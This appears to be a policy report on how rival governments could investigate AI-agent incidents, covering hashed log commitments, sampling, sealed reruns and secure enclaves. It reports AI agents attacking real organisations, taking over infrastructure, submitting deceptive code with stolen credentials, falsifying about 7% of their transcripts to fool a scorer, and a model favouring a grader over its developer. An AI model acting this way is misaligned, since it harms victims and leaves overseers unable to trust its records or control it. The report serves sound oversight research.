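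Anthropic's work on its own incidents suggests how much this can matter. In July the company said that its models had attacked real targets because they took them for part of a simulation, as the models had written in their reasoning. Anthropic then reran Claude Mythos 5 from various points in its transcript, changing the evidence each time. Clearer evidence that the systems were real had little effect on the model's behaviour, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now says that it should not have made such strong claims about the model's beliefs. In another incident, a research model stopped its attack once it recognised that the target was real, but when Anthropic reran that moment, the model usually continued.

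A genuine and complete transcript can therefore still mislead investigators about why an agent acted. An American developer might send the engineers in Chengdu a transcript in which the agent repeatedly says that the hospital is a simulation. To test whether this explains the agent's actions, someone has to run the model under conditions that both states accept.

The other gaps were smaller. The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions, which OpenAI said it could not reconstruct with the time and computing power available. The investigators estimated these times and checked their estimates against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. The estimates were good enough to establish the order of events, but matching a developer's records to a victim's logs could require more precision. The investigators could not search OpenAI's systems themselves and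 had to ask for each dataset. Their private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased others. OpenAI could also redact anything that was not already public.

The investigation's scope excluded more than the redactions did. The investigators could not examine how training had produced the behaviour, whether the agents attacked other targets for unrelated reasons, or how agents went on to compromise OpenAI's infrastructure up to 19 July. They also had no mandate to judge OpenAI's safeguards or response. The public knows about the 27 June alert from OpenAI's account, which METR and Redwood did not see before publication and did not verify. Yet a rival government would probably first ask whether the developer knew its agents were misbehaving and let them run.

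### Whose AI reads the logs

Roughly 7% of the transcripts contained small falsifications by the agents, apparently meant to fool an automated scorer more than any human reader. Wijk and colleagues found only obvious cases but could not rule out subtler ones. A record can therefore be false even if nobody, including the company that kept it, has altered it since it was saved. In a dispute between states, investigators would have to compare the record with something the agent could not reach, such as the victim's logs.

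The volume of evidence was also a problem. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments in which models process text, and three people could not have read them in six days. The investigators gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's own model, which had been used in the attack. OpenAI raised their usage limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. It also turned off the safeguards against hacking requests, which had been interfering with the analysis.

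These AI readers made mistakes that a careful person probably would not have made. One left out a large amount of data when preparing a chart. Another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. An early search for deception missed the falsified records, and a later search designed to find them still missed some cases the investigators knew about. The readers wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, so checking their work was a large job.

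The AI readers' accounts also tended to favour the attacking agents. One agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless-sounding description, but the AI reader's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators had a second AI reader review the episode, its response suggested that the first might have made the behaviour sound too worrying, since other agents had approved that behaviour. Wijk and colleagues noticed no outright lie from GPT-5.6 Sol, but they doubt they would have caught one.

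Anthropic had similar trouble when an AI-assisted search of about 141,000 of its transcripts missed a set of relevant ones. The company found a fourth incident only while gathering material for METR. It also tested whether new automated monitors, which read a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness, would have caught the earlier incidents. They would have missed the one involving Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing real was at stake.

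The commercial models that Hugging Face tried first refused to process the attack logs because their safeguards could not distinguish investigators from attackers. Hugging Face then used GLM-5.2, a downloadable model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own machines, which also avoided sending the stolen credentials to an outside company. A Chinese model thus helped to analyse an attack by American models, apparently without objection from anyone.

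Chinese experts would have little reason to trust a summary produced by the suspected developer's model, and American officials would not send confidential transcripts to a model running in China. Each side could instead choose a downloadable model, and the host could run both on machines with no outside connection. People from both countries would then read the passages on which the two models disagreed, along with a random sample of the rest. Beforehand, they could also plant known events in practice transcripts and measure how many each model found.

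This would expose errors that only one model made, but not errors that both shared. Each government might also suspect that the other had trained its model to overlook certain things. Having people read random samples of the transcripts gives limited protection against that, because the transcripts are long and the investigators found them hard to interpret. The governments would have to choose the models before an incident, since approving a foreign model for use on sensitive records could easily take longer than the six days that METR and Redwood had.

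### Whether the inquiry was independent

Critics said the arrangement should not be called independent. OpenAI had picked the dates, agreed the questions and kept the power to redact, and METR depended on the company's goodwill to be invited to the next inquiry. Some also thought it unacceptable to rely on a model that had taken part in the attack, and argued that the law should require companies to open serious incidents to outsiders.

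METR concedes much of this in its report. Wijk and colleagues write that their work depends on good relations with AI companies, and that they knew a damaging report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again. They say this affected judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction. They still stand by their conclusions, and they praise OpenAI for bringing them in while its own investigation was under way.

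The critics are right about the structure of the inquiry, because OpenAI could have ended it after the first visit and left the public with a report based on less than a third of the evidence. But the investigators did have the right to describe the terms of their access, and they had a short statement on the first page that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where the text notes otherwise. If the two sides had failed to agree on how to describe an important redaction, readers would have learned from the statement that one existed. Rival states could use a similar statement even if they agreed on little else about secrecy.

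METR's agreement with Anthropic has wider terms. It covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and allows Anthropic's employees to share confidential information. It initially runs for eight weeks, and Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as METR thinks necessary. In a letter released by the Office of Rep. Casar, members of Congress have asked Anthropic to publish METR's findings in full and to name a date. METR had published no findings by the end of September, when the eight weeks were probably still running, and it is unclear whether METR has reported since.

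### The evidence, by type

Ordinary repairs nearly destroyed some of the evidence the Hugging Face investigators needed. When OpenAI switched to a fresh copy of the package store on 6 July, the new copy lacked the agents' earlier messages, although the company says it preserved the old storage. The investigators saw only one transcript from before that date. OpenAI copied the later message board on 20 July, after agents had regained administrator control of the store and could have edited the board. Hugging Face also rebuilt the machines that the intruder had compromised.

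The table lists the evidence an inquiry might need. It includes account records, which did not matter in July because OpenAI was running the agents itself. The estimates in the last column are rough because companies keep records for very different lengths of time.

| Evidence | Question it answers | Who holds it | How fast it disappears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victim's system logs | What did the intruder do here, and when? | The harmed organisation | Days to months; at once if someone rebuilds a machine without copying it |
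| Logs of services used along the way | What route did the attack take? | Outside companies, perhaps in a third country | Hours to weeks, since some sandboxes exist only briefly |
| Customer account records | Who started the agent? | The developer or a cloud company | Usually months or longer |
| Task and instructions | Did anyone order the attack? | The developer, or a customer running its own copy of the model | As fast as the transcript that contains them |
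| Transcripts | What did each agent do, and what reasons did it give? | The developer, or a customer running its own copy of the model | Small parts during the run; the rest when the holder deletes them |
| Messages between agents | Did the agents cooperate, and are any transcripts missing? | Whoever runs the system where the agents left them | Days; a routine repair can erase them |
| Compute records | How many agents ran, and for how long? | The developer or a cloud company | Weeks to months |
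| The exact version of the model | Would it do the same again, and under what conditions? | The developer | As soon as the developer locks or deletes it |
| Training data and training records | Where did the behaviour come from? | The developer | Months or longer; sooner for intermediate versions of the model |
| Internal alerts and staff messages | What did the developer know, and when? | The developer | Days to months, depending on deletion settings |
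| Staff recollections | How did the company compile the records, and what do they leave out? | The developer's employees | Weeks, as memories fade and people leave |

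## Records that a rival could check

If American officials gave the engineers in Chengdu a transcript, the engineers would first want to know whether anyone had edited it. Unlike METR and Redwood, which had been invited in by a company, they would be dealing with a government they suspected. Cryptography can settle this doubt with little effort. Every day, before anyone knows which records will matter, the developer sends the other side a short fingerprint of everything it logged. The other side can't read the records from the fingerprint, but can use it to detect any later change to them.

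### From log entry to daily fingerprint

The developer first has to write its records somewhere the agent cannot reach. OpenAI's agents took control of the package store that held their messages, and some put false entries in their own transcripts. A separate logging machine could copy each instruction, output and result as it passes between the model and its tools, and block changes to earlier entries. It should get each command's result from the computer that ran it, not from the agent's account. It should also record the time of every action, which OpenAI's transcripts did not do.

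The developer then hashes each record. A hash function turns a file of any length into a number of fixed length, which is 32 bytes for the widely used SHA-256. Changing one comma in a transcript produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to recover a long file from its hash or to make a second file with the same hash. The developer makes a hash commitment by giving the hash to someone else. If it later swaps the file, the new file's hash will not match the one it gave.

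Short records need extra protection because an outsider can guess them. If a record contains only a customer's name, an analyst could hash every plausible name and look for a match. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) estimates that a single specialised chip could work out any meaningful passage of fewer than about seven tokens from its hash within a month. The usual remedy is to attach a long random number to each record before hashing it, and to disclose that number only with the record.

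A large developer might produce millions of records a day, so it combines their hashes in a Merkle tree. It joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats the process on the results until only one hash, the root, remains. Suppose the 1,300 transcripts from the OpenAI inquiry had all come from one day. The first round would reduce 1,300 hashes to 650, the second to 325, and the eleventh would produce the root. When a round has an odd number of hashes, the last one is paired with a fixed filler value. Changing any transcript would change every hash above it, including the root.

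Each day the developer sends the root and the number of records to the other government, to a neutral party, or preferably to both, so that neither recipient can claim to have received something different. Each recipient notes when they arrive. Recipients can infer a little about how busy the company was from the count, but nothing from the root. If the governments distrust each other's hash functions, the developer can hash everything twice, with SHA-256 and with SM3, the Chinese national standard.

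After an incident, the developer hands over only the relevant transcripts. Each comes with a proof, made up of its random number and the partner hash from each of the 11 rounds. The 11 hashes take 352 bytes, at 32 bytes each. The investigators hash the transcript, combine the result with the first partner hash, and continue up the tree. If they reach the root that the developer lodged, the transcript is unchanged since that day. The proof reveals nothing about the other 1,299 records. For 1,300 records, the developer could instead have lodged the whole list of hashes, which would take only about 42 kilobytes. The tree is more useful for larger collections. For 100 million records, the list would take 3.2 gigabytes, but a proof would need only 27 hashes.

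Rivals have shared simple safety technology like this before. In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonation (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025, *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*). The early locks were simple enough to explain without giving away weapons secrets. Hash functions are already public, so the two governments would reveal even less by sharing them.

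### Unaltered is not the same as true

A matching root proves that nobody changed the record after the developer lodged the root. This would have been very useful in July, when OpenAI took a week to discover that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face. If OpenAI had lodged roots daily, outsiders would have held the last relevant one for about six days before the company knew it had a reason to alter the record.

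Hash commitments give much weaker protection against someone who knows on the day that there is something to hide. An intelligence agency that had ordered the attack on the hospital could lodge a false transcript that evening, or lodge both a true one and an innocent one and choose between them later. It could also run the attack on a machine whose records are never lodged. Hash commitments are therefore most useful for accidents, where the people keeping the records had no reason to lie at the time. Accidents are also when an innocent government most needs a way to be believed.

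A root also doesn't show that the developer logged everything. If the records are numbered consecutively, investigators will notice when the developer withholds one, but not when it never logged a run. To find unlogged runs, they need a second record, such as the agents' messages that METR and Redwood used.

### How many records to check

A computer can compare thousands of transcripts with their roots in moments. Finding records that were already false when the developer lodged them takes much longer, because someone has to compare each one with other evidence, and investigators will probably have time for only a sample. If they check n records, the probability that they catch at least one altered record is

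1 − (1 − ps)^n

where p is the share of records that someone has altered and s is the chance that a check spots an altered record. Any one check succeeds with probability ps, so all n fail with probability (1 − ps)^n.

If p is 7%, roughly the share of transcripts that OpenAI's agents falsified, and n is 50, investigators whose checks are perfect (s = 1) have about a 97% chance of finding at least one falsified transcript. If each check has only a 50% chance of spotting a falsified transcript (s = 0.5), the chance of finding at least one falls to about 83%. The total number of records hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 3,200 perfect checks would have a 96% chance of detecting misreporting in 0.1% of records, whatever the volume of data.

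The formula assumes that investigators draw the sample at random and that the checks succeed or fail independently. Neither government should choose the sample, and neither would trust the other's random numbers. They could solve this with a digital coin flip, which Cankaya and colleagues use for a different purpose. Each side picks a random number and submits a hash of it. Once both hashes are in, the two sides reveal their numbers, and a computer combines them to select the records. Neither side can steer the result, because each commits to its number before seeing the other's.

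Independence is harder to arrange. Suppose one AI model reads all 50 transcripts, and there is an even chance that it cannot recognise the forger's method. On average it still spots half the forgeries, but the probability of catching at least one drops to about 49%, and reading more transcripts cannot raise it above 50%. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures on the falsified OpenAI records suggest this is a realistic worry. A second reader with different weaknesses would help more than a larger sample.

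Sampling is also a poor way to find a single decisive forgery. If a government had altered only the transcript that contained the order to attack the hospital, a random sample of 50 of the 1,300 transcripts would have less than a 4% chance of including it. Investigators should therefore read every transcript connected with the hospital and check a random sample of the rest for signs of wider tampering or a faulty search.

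### Accounting for the chips

A compute record begins with an inventory of the chips in a data centre and the scheduler's log of which job ran on which chips. The developer can hash and lodge both as it does transcripts. Electricity meters and network equipment provide measurements that the scheduler does not control, so investigators can check the log against them. If the log shows a rack as idle from 2 to 6 a.m. but the meter shows it drawing full power, the discrepancy needs an explanation.

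Comparing how long chips were busy with how long the declared jobs should have taken may not reveal whether a hidden job ran. Suppose 1,000 chips were busy for six hours, or 6,000 chip-hours, and the declared jobs would have needed 3,000 chip-hours at half the chips' maximum speed. A hidden job might have used the rest, or the declared jobs might have run at a quarter of maximum speed. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper, report that the rate at which chips do useful work can vary from below 1% to around 90% of the maximum. They propose estimating the work from power use or matching the power pattern to the declared job. However, the estimate requires a detailed model of the chip, and a dishonest operator might be able to imitate the pattern. A commercial service also processes many customers' requests together on the same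 chips, so even a perfect schedule would not identify the customer who started the agent.

Investigators can test a claim more directly by re-running part of the work. Baker and colleagues describe how to do this for both main uses of AI chips. To check a claim about training, the verifier picks two neighbouring saved versions of the model and repeats the training between them. To check a claim about a model in use, the verifier repeats a random selection of requests. For an agent, investigators could feed the recorded instructions and command results back into the same version of the model and see whether it produces the recorded text. They would not need to access the hospital's servers again, but they would need a secure place to run the model.

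Anthropic reran its models to see what else they might have done, but a rerun here would be meant to confirm that the model had produced the text at all. Cankaya and colleagues cite work showing that the same chips, software and grouping of requests can give identical results down to the last bit. The developer would have to log those settings and the random seed, the number from which the software derives its random choices. A transcript that an official had written by hand would probably fail this check. A careful forger could instead give the real model an innocent task and keep that transcript, which would pass. Only a comparison with the commands on the hospital's server would expose the deception.

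A design by Cankaya and colleagues would make such comparisons much stronger. Monitoring equipment on every cable into and out of a data centre would hash all the traffic and send the timestamped hashes to the other state. The operator would keep the traffic itself and, when challenged, produce the part that matched a given hash in a secure facility. Optical splitters, which passively divide a beam of light, would let each side watch the other's equipment without interfering, so the states would not need to agree on a processor that both trusted. The idea builds on the "digital perimeters" that Ben Harack and colleagues at Oxford described in 2025.

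Cankaya and colleagues' device is meant to stop a state from smuggling out the results of forbidden computing, and they concede that it would not directly prevent hidden work inside the building. That limitation matters less after an attack, because an agent in Virginia cannot break into a hospital in Chengdu without sending traffic out. The operator could produce the traffic from 02:10 to 05:40, the investigators could match it to hashes that China already held, and the engineers could compare the commands in it with those on the hospital's server. If the agent had worked through a rented machine in a third country, as OpenAI's agents did with an outside sandbox, the traffic would lead investigators only as far as that machine.

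Storage would be affordable. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a data centre with 100,000 chips would, in the worst case, send out 1,260 petabytes a year, which would fit on about €22.5 million worth of hard drives, or less than 1% of the cost of the centre. The political obstacle would be much greater, because the scheme works only if the other state can satisfy itself that no unmonitored cable leaves the building. Daily roots require no foreign equipment or visits, so the governments could start with them.

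### What works today

Researchers developed most of these methods to verify limits on building or deploying AI, not to investigate incidents. Baker and colleagues trace partial re-running to papers from 2021 and 2023. Yonadav Shavit, who wrote the 2023 paper, also proposed that chips log values for inspectors to check. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists as unsolved the problem of verifying which chips trained a model and for how long. It also warns that some of the methods could give a regulator far-reaching control over chips.

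Baker and colleagues organise the options into six layers, each of which could in principle detect violations without the others: security features inside the chips, network taps, physical sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. They think the layers that depend on people are the most readily available, but are unsure how well these would work against a small and loyal group. They expect that a determined state could get around the technical layers until research has made substantial progress.

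| Method | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Hashes and timestamps | Mature technology; stock exchanges already use tapping and timestamping equipment to keep records of trades | A duty on AI developers to lodge hashes |
| Certificates signed by the chip | A limited open-source version | Chips secure enough to trust, and assurance that nobody can suppress a certificate |
| Re-running part of a job | A few training experiments; exact repetition of a model's output under fixed conditions | Reliable defences against code written to fool the check |
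| Power and other sensors | Ordinary electricity meters | A dependable way to convert readings into work done |
| Taps between chips or servers | Designs | A way to tell from the data which program ran |
| Hashing all traffic at the boundary | Commercial components and a slow software simulation | A working device |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Long use in other fields | Evidence of how they perform against a state that hides a small operation |

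An incident may also be too small to detect. Baker and colleagues designed their scheme for thousands of advanced chips working for months, whereas the attack on Hugging Face lasted a few days. They acknowledge that a small deployment could fall within the sensors' margin of error. They think network taps and features inside the chips might catch smaller uses, but these methods are among the least finished.

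Incident investigators have one advantage over treaty inspectors, who must establish that a state did nothing forbidden anywhere. In the Chengdu case, investigators could begin with a much narrower claim, that a particular job ran on particular machines for three and a half hours. Baker and colleagues note that a verifier can skip or simplify some steps when it only has to confirm a positive claim like this.

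### When the records have expired

A root can outlast the record behind it. If a developer deletes its transcripts after 30 days and the hospital finds the intrusion after 60, the other side will hold a valid root for transcripts that no longer exist. Discovery can easily take that long, as two of the organisations that Anthropic's models had entered did not know about the intrusion until the company told them. Automatic alarms are not a reliable trigger for saving evidence either. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

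A protocol could set a minimum retention period for everyone and require companies to suspend deletion once they are notified of an incident. The minimum matters more, because a suspension saves only records that have not already been deleted. A one-year minimum would cover many incidents that are discovered late, and the estimate for the 100,000-chip centre suggests that companies could afford the storage. Customers might well object. Sidhu and colleagues point out that logging user data raises privacy concerns and that removing names does not reliably prevent identification. Developers could encrypt old transcripts and divide the key between two custodians, so that no single employee could read them.

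The retention rule should cover more than transcripts. According to Sidhu and colleagues, investigators also need records of changes to an agent's task or permissions, the safeguards in force, and who approved what. These records would help show whether an agent had strayed from its task or someone had widened the task shortly before the incident. Companies that rent out sandboxes and other short-lived machines would need a retention rule too.

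### Models and machines outside the system

When someone privately runs an open-weight model, one whose weights the developer has published, nobody lodges any records, and investigators may not be able to identify the model from the victim's logs. They would then have to trace the network traffic to a machine and find out who controlled it, which is ordinary police work and may require a third country's help.

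If that machine belongs to a cloud company, the company will at least have a customer account and a bill. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) finds that providers can already estimate how much computing a customer used and tell large-scale training from everyday use of a model. They mostly cannot check which model the customer ran, or on what data, without looking at confidential material. A provider could therefore confirm that an account was running some AI model at 02:10, but probably not what instruction the model had.

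When a suspect rents servers, the evidence may also be in another country. For example, a Chinese company might rent American-owned machines in Malaysia. Beijing would have authority over the customer, Washington would have influence over the provider, and Malaysia would have jurisdiction over the building. The two governments could reduce the problem by requiring their own cloud companies to lodge account and job records for all their servers, including those abroad. Local law might still prevent a company from handing over the records, so the countries that host the most servers would need to agree to the handover in advance.

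Baker and colleagues suggest that reporting duties could help show whether a cloud provider or its customer is to blame for breaking a rule. If a provider or host government reports a violation, that would suggest the customer is to blame, whereas one that stays silent might be complicit. Silence seems to be weaker evidence of complicity in AI incidents. A company may stay silent because it does not know what its own agents have done, as OpenAI did in July, and a cloud company would usually know even less about its customers' agents.

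Undeclared chips are the hardest case, because every check on compute records starts from a list of chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) argues that if owners could tamper with the controls on their chips, verifiers need to know where the chips are so that inspections and cameras can rule out tampering. Inspectors could look for undeclared chips by tracing samples from the factory, studying satellite images or questioning suppliers' staff. These measures might reveal a hidden data centre, but they would be much less likely to reveal a few servers in an office, which could be enough to run the agent that attacked the hospital.

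Lodged records could help the United States show what the agent had done if it ran on a declared machine. But if the United States claimed that no American machine was involved, its companies could search every lodged transcript for the hospital's address and find nothing, and Beijing could still reply that the attack came from a machine whose records nobody had lodged.

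## Showing a model without giving it away

The engineers in Chengdu could learn what the agent did that night from a transcript that matched its lodged hash. To find out whether it would do the same again, someone would have to run the model, and the United States would find access to the model harder to promise than anything else in a protocol. Unlike a log of one event, a working model is useful to anyone who can operate it, and the operator learns something from every session about how to imitate it or get around its safeguards.

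Losing the weights would be worst, but visitors can learn a lot without them. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that evaluators who see the probabilities a model gives to possible next tokens can use them to work out its size and parts of its architecture. Evaluators who study its safety filters may learn how to bypass them, including in the public version if it uses the same filters. An inquiry would often need a version with the safeguards off, as they were during OpenAI's July tests, and a dishonest visitor could ask that version for help with a real attack. Its answers would also show Chinese officials how good American models are at hacking.

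Leaving the model with a neutral body would only shift the risk to that body. METR (2026) disclosed that hackers targeted it in a sustained campaign in May, possibly to get access to frontier models. Around the same time, a flaw in METR's public transcript viewer made some output from private models accessible, though METR found no sign that the hackers had noticed. A body that held models for a US–China inquiry would have to withstand intelligence services, which have more skill and patience.

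### Five levels of access

How much a developer will show depends heavily on who is asking. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR access to their most capable internal models for a risk assessment, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), but none of them would give a Chinese ministry the same access. Charnock and colleagues divide access for safety testing into black-box (seeing only what the model outputs), grey-box (seeing some of its internal workings) and white-box (seeing and adjusting everything). An inquiry between rivals needs more levels at the restrictive end, because the host may not want visitors to operate the model themselves.

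| Access | What it can establish | What it gives away |
|---|---|---|
| Written answers | The developer's account, which later evidence may contradict | Only what the developer chooses to write |
| Agreed queries, run by the host | How the model responds to known questions, if the host ran the right model | Some outputs; the host also learns what the visitors suspect |
| Queries typed by the visitors | How the model responds to questions nobody prepared for | A wider view of its abilities and weak points |
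| Reruns in a sealed copy of the incident | How often the model repeats the act, and what changes the rate | The model's hacking methods; the layout of the victim's network |
| Inspection of reasoning, weights or training data | Whether training rewarded the behaviour | Training methods and, in the worst case, the weights |

Suppose the engineers want to know whether this model would break into a hospital again if someone gave it the same practice task and never mentioned a hospital.

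The developer could reply in writing that it had tested the model and seen no repeat of the incident. The engineers would have to take its word for this, but the reply would still be useful if it were specific. If the developer states that it ran a named version 200 times with safeguards off, and that no run left the practice network, it takes a risk because the statement could turn out to be false. It takes no such risk by saying "We have found no evidence of a continuing problem."

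The two sides could agree on 50 prompts that recreate the point where the model found the hospital's server, and the host could run them and return the outputs. The engineers would then need to know that the host had used the right model. A hash of the weights, if the developer had lodged one before the incident, could show that the file was unchanged, and repeating part of a known transcript would help to show that this file produced the answers. But a host that sees the prompts first can prepare for them, for example by adding a hidden instruction to behave well. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that outside evaluators need secrecy as much as model owners do, but agreeing on prompts with the host gives up the evaluators' secrecy.

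Visitors who can type their own questions can follow up on a strange answer. They should use a terminal on the host's premises, because a remote login can be stolen. In March 2026 a thief took one of METR's access keys for public models and used about $600,000 worth of credits over three weeks. The bigger limitation is that a conversation gives visitors only the model's description of what it would do, and it may act differently as an agent that has tools and has been working for six hours on a task where it is stuck.

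In a **sealed rerun**, the investigators rebuild the practice task, the tools and the hospital's network on isolated machines, start the agent from the original instructions and count how often it attacks. This gives by far the best answer to the engineers' question, because it produces a rate. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, ran one hacking challenge 122 times in July 2026 and later found that agents had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of the runs, or about 8%. Those runs covered several models, so 8% is not the rate for any one of them. But the engineers would learn much more from a similar count for a single model than from a single transcript.

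Investigators need enough reruns to detect rare behavior. If a model attacks in 8% of runs, there is about a 19% chance of seeing no attacks in 20 reruns, and it takes 36 reruns to bring that chance below 5%. If investigators see no attacks in 300 reruns, they can be 95% confident that the copy's attack rate is below about 1%. Even a 1% rate could explain an accident, though. A developer that ran 500 independent copies, each with a 1% chance of attacking, would have had a 99% chance of at least one attack.

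British investigators got their figure because the agents had live internet access, which is also why the test did harm. OpenAI (2026) describes a separate case in which the testing company Irregular gave a fictional target a name that happened to match a real web domain. A configuration error had left the test connected to the internet, and an OpenAI model broke into the real site. Semafor reported that Irregular has since cut off all internet access for the models it tests. A copy of the Chengdu incident would need the same isolation, with imitation websites in place of real ones. If the imitation is poor, the model may detect this and behave differently.

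China would also have to reveal sensitive information. The copy must include a map of the hospital's network, including the flaw that let the agent in, which other Chinese hospitals may also have. Chinese engineers could replace the patient records with invented ones and fix the flaw in other hospitals before handing over the copy.

Reading the model's reasoning during the reruns would help explain the rate, although Anthropic's experience suggests treating the stated reasons with caution. Training records could show whether the behaviour was a fluke or something the developer had unintentionally taught. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that OpenAI found complex cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model in the Hugging Face attack, and that training then reinforced it.

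Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, has proposed that outsiders should be able to examine versions of the model saved during training, the training data and tasks, and the developer's decisions when it saw warning signs. MINT Research describes an Apollo experiment on saved versions of OpenAI's o3. In one scenario, a late version followed the automated grader over the developer's wishes 87% of the time, compared with 40% for an earlier version. A comparison like this would show the engineers in Chengdu whether training had been making an attack more likely.

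The weights would add little to the answer to the engineers' question, because the reruns show the behaviour directly. A protocol could reasonably promise sealed reruns, leave training records to be negotiated case by case and rule out handing over weights. None of these levels of access would reveal whether someone had ordered the attack, because a model that attacks hospitals unprompted can also follow an order to attack one.

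### Managed access

Arms inspectors have long had to examine places that hold secrets unrelated to the inspection. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member state can request a challenge inspection of any site in another member state, including a military base or a private factory. The host must let the inspectors in, but it can limit what they see under rules called managed access.

Under the convention's verification annex, the host may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It may limit sample analysis to checking for chemicals on the treaty's lists or their breakdown products. It may also ask the inspectors to choose a certain number of buildings at random instead of entering all of them. If the host withholds something, it must make every reasonable effort to address the inspectors' concern in another way.

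That last duty would be the most useful to copy. In the Chengdu case, American officials could refuse to let Chinese engineers type queries into an unreleased model, but would then have to offer an alternative, such as running the queries for them while they watched. The other rules apply fairly directly, so the developer could hide other customers' work and the visitors could choose which of the remaining transcripts to read.

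No state has ever requested a challenge inspection, so managed access is untested in the situation it was mainly written for, where one government openly suspects another of cheating. States have more practical experience with limiting the instruments. Inspectors from the convention's organisation can set their chemical analysis software to report only substances on an agreed list. The Open Skies Treaty allows members to make observation flights over each other's territory. Bucknall and colleagues note that the sensors have a fixed resolution and that the observed state may inspect the aircraft first or supply its own. The AI equivalent would be a test program that both governments had examined before the visit.

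Another method, used by companies, is the clean team, which works less well between rival states. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes clean teams as people who see confidential information but stay out of their organisation's competitive decisions. Two firms can enforce this through a contract and the courts. American courts could do little about a Chinese engineer who went home and joined a model developer, and she would still remember what she had seen.

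### The box with red and green lights

The United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) worked on a harder version of this problem in the Trilateral Initiative, from 1996 to 2002. The two states were considering placing plutonium from their weapons programmes under IAEA monitoring, including pieces whose shape and composition were still secret. Inspectors would have to confirm what was in a closed container without learning anything secret about it.

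The engineers' solution was an information barrier. Detectors measured the neutrons and gamma rays coming from the container, and a computer in a shielded cabinet compared the measurements with agreed thresholds. The inspectors saw only lights, green for yes and red for no, which showed whether the container held plutonium, whether the plutonium was weapons-grade, and whether there was more than an agreed mass. If someone opened the cabinet during a measurement, the system was supposed to shut down before it could reveal anything.

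Both sides had to trust the box. The host feared that it contained a hidden recorder, while the inspectors feared that a box the host had built or kept would show green whatever was inside the container. Letting the inspectors take the box away to examine it after a measurement would ease their fear but increase the host's. Engineers proposed using simple parts and open designs, and testing the box on plutonium samples with known, unclassified properties. They also proposed building several identical copies, so that the inspectors could pick some at random to take apart and the host could use the others.

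The initiative ended in 2002 with no system in use and no agreement in force. Russian and American laboratories kept working on the device and demonstrated one in 2009 at Sarov, a Russian nuclear weapons centre. The technical work had progressed further than the political negotiations, but nobody has tested the device in a real dispute.

A similar box for AI would run the sealed copy and display one answer, for example whether the agent left its assigned network in more than 5% of 300 runs. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes secure hardware that could assure both sides it reveals only a test's result. But the comparison with plutonium fails in several ways.

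Unlike plutonium, a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave better than usual. A developer can also retrain a model in hours while keeping a copy of the original, so the box has to confirm which version it is running. The nuclear inspectors knew their three questions in advance, whereas METR and Redwood discovered only on their third visit, by reading widely, that agents had falsified records. A green or red light can only answer a question that inspectors already know to ask, so it would not have revealed the falsification. Information barriers would therefore be most useful late in an inquiry, when the two sides have narrowed their disagreement to something they can count.

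Russia and the United States also had less to lose from nuclear inspections, because each already had thousands of working warheads and inspectors could not leave with one. Someone who copies a model's weights has the whole product, and one rival state may be well behind the other.

### What secure enclaves have achieved

A secure enclave is the closest thing to an information barrier that AI developers can use today. It is an area of a computer that encrypts everything in its memory so that even the computer's owner cannot read it. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains how two parties who distrust each other can share one. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip and publishes certificates that let outsiders recognise the chip's signature. When the enclave starts, it hashes each layer of its software and signs the result. One party sends the model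 and the other sends the test only after both have checked that these hashes match the software they expected. The enclave then runs code that both have approved, releases the agreed result and shuts down.

Some of that code may be secret. Trask and colleagues would allow a party to black out parts of its code if the enclave can show that those parts only call functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out. The evaluator then knows that the hidden code cannot leak the questions, even though the evaluator doesn't know what that code does.

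In 2024, the software nonprofit OpenMined ran an early trial with Anthropic and the British institute. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) reports that each side could approve or block every computation and that the evaluation took under two hours. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* notes that the trial protected only public material (the old model GPT-2 and part of a biology dataset). Beresford (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, ran safety benchmarks in a different kind of enclave and got the expected results, but at 21.7 times the cost of running the model on an ordinary AI chip.

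The first test with real secrets on both sides took place in the summer of 2026. AVERI, an American nonprofit that works on AI auditing, tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on unused prompts from AILuminate, a private safety benchmark. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran its own set of prompts. The evaluators did not see the weights, and Google did not see the prompts. Trask and colleagues put the computing overhead at less than 5%, citing NVIDIA's measurements of its own chips. They found that legal agreements and code review were a bigger obstacle than computing. AVERI gave Google a confidential report, and nobody published a safety score, according to MINT Research. The public therefore learned only that the method ran, which no one had shown before.

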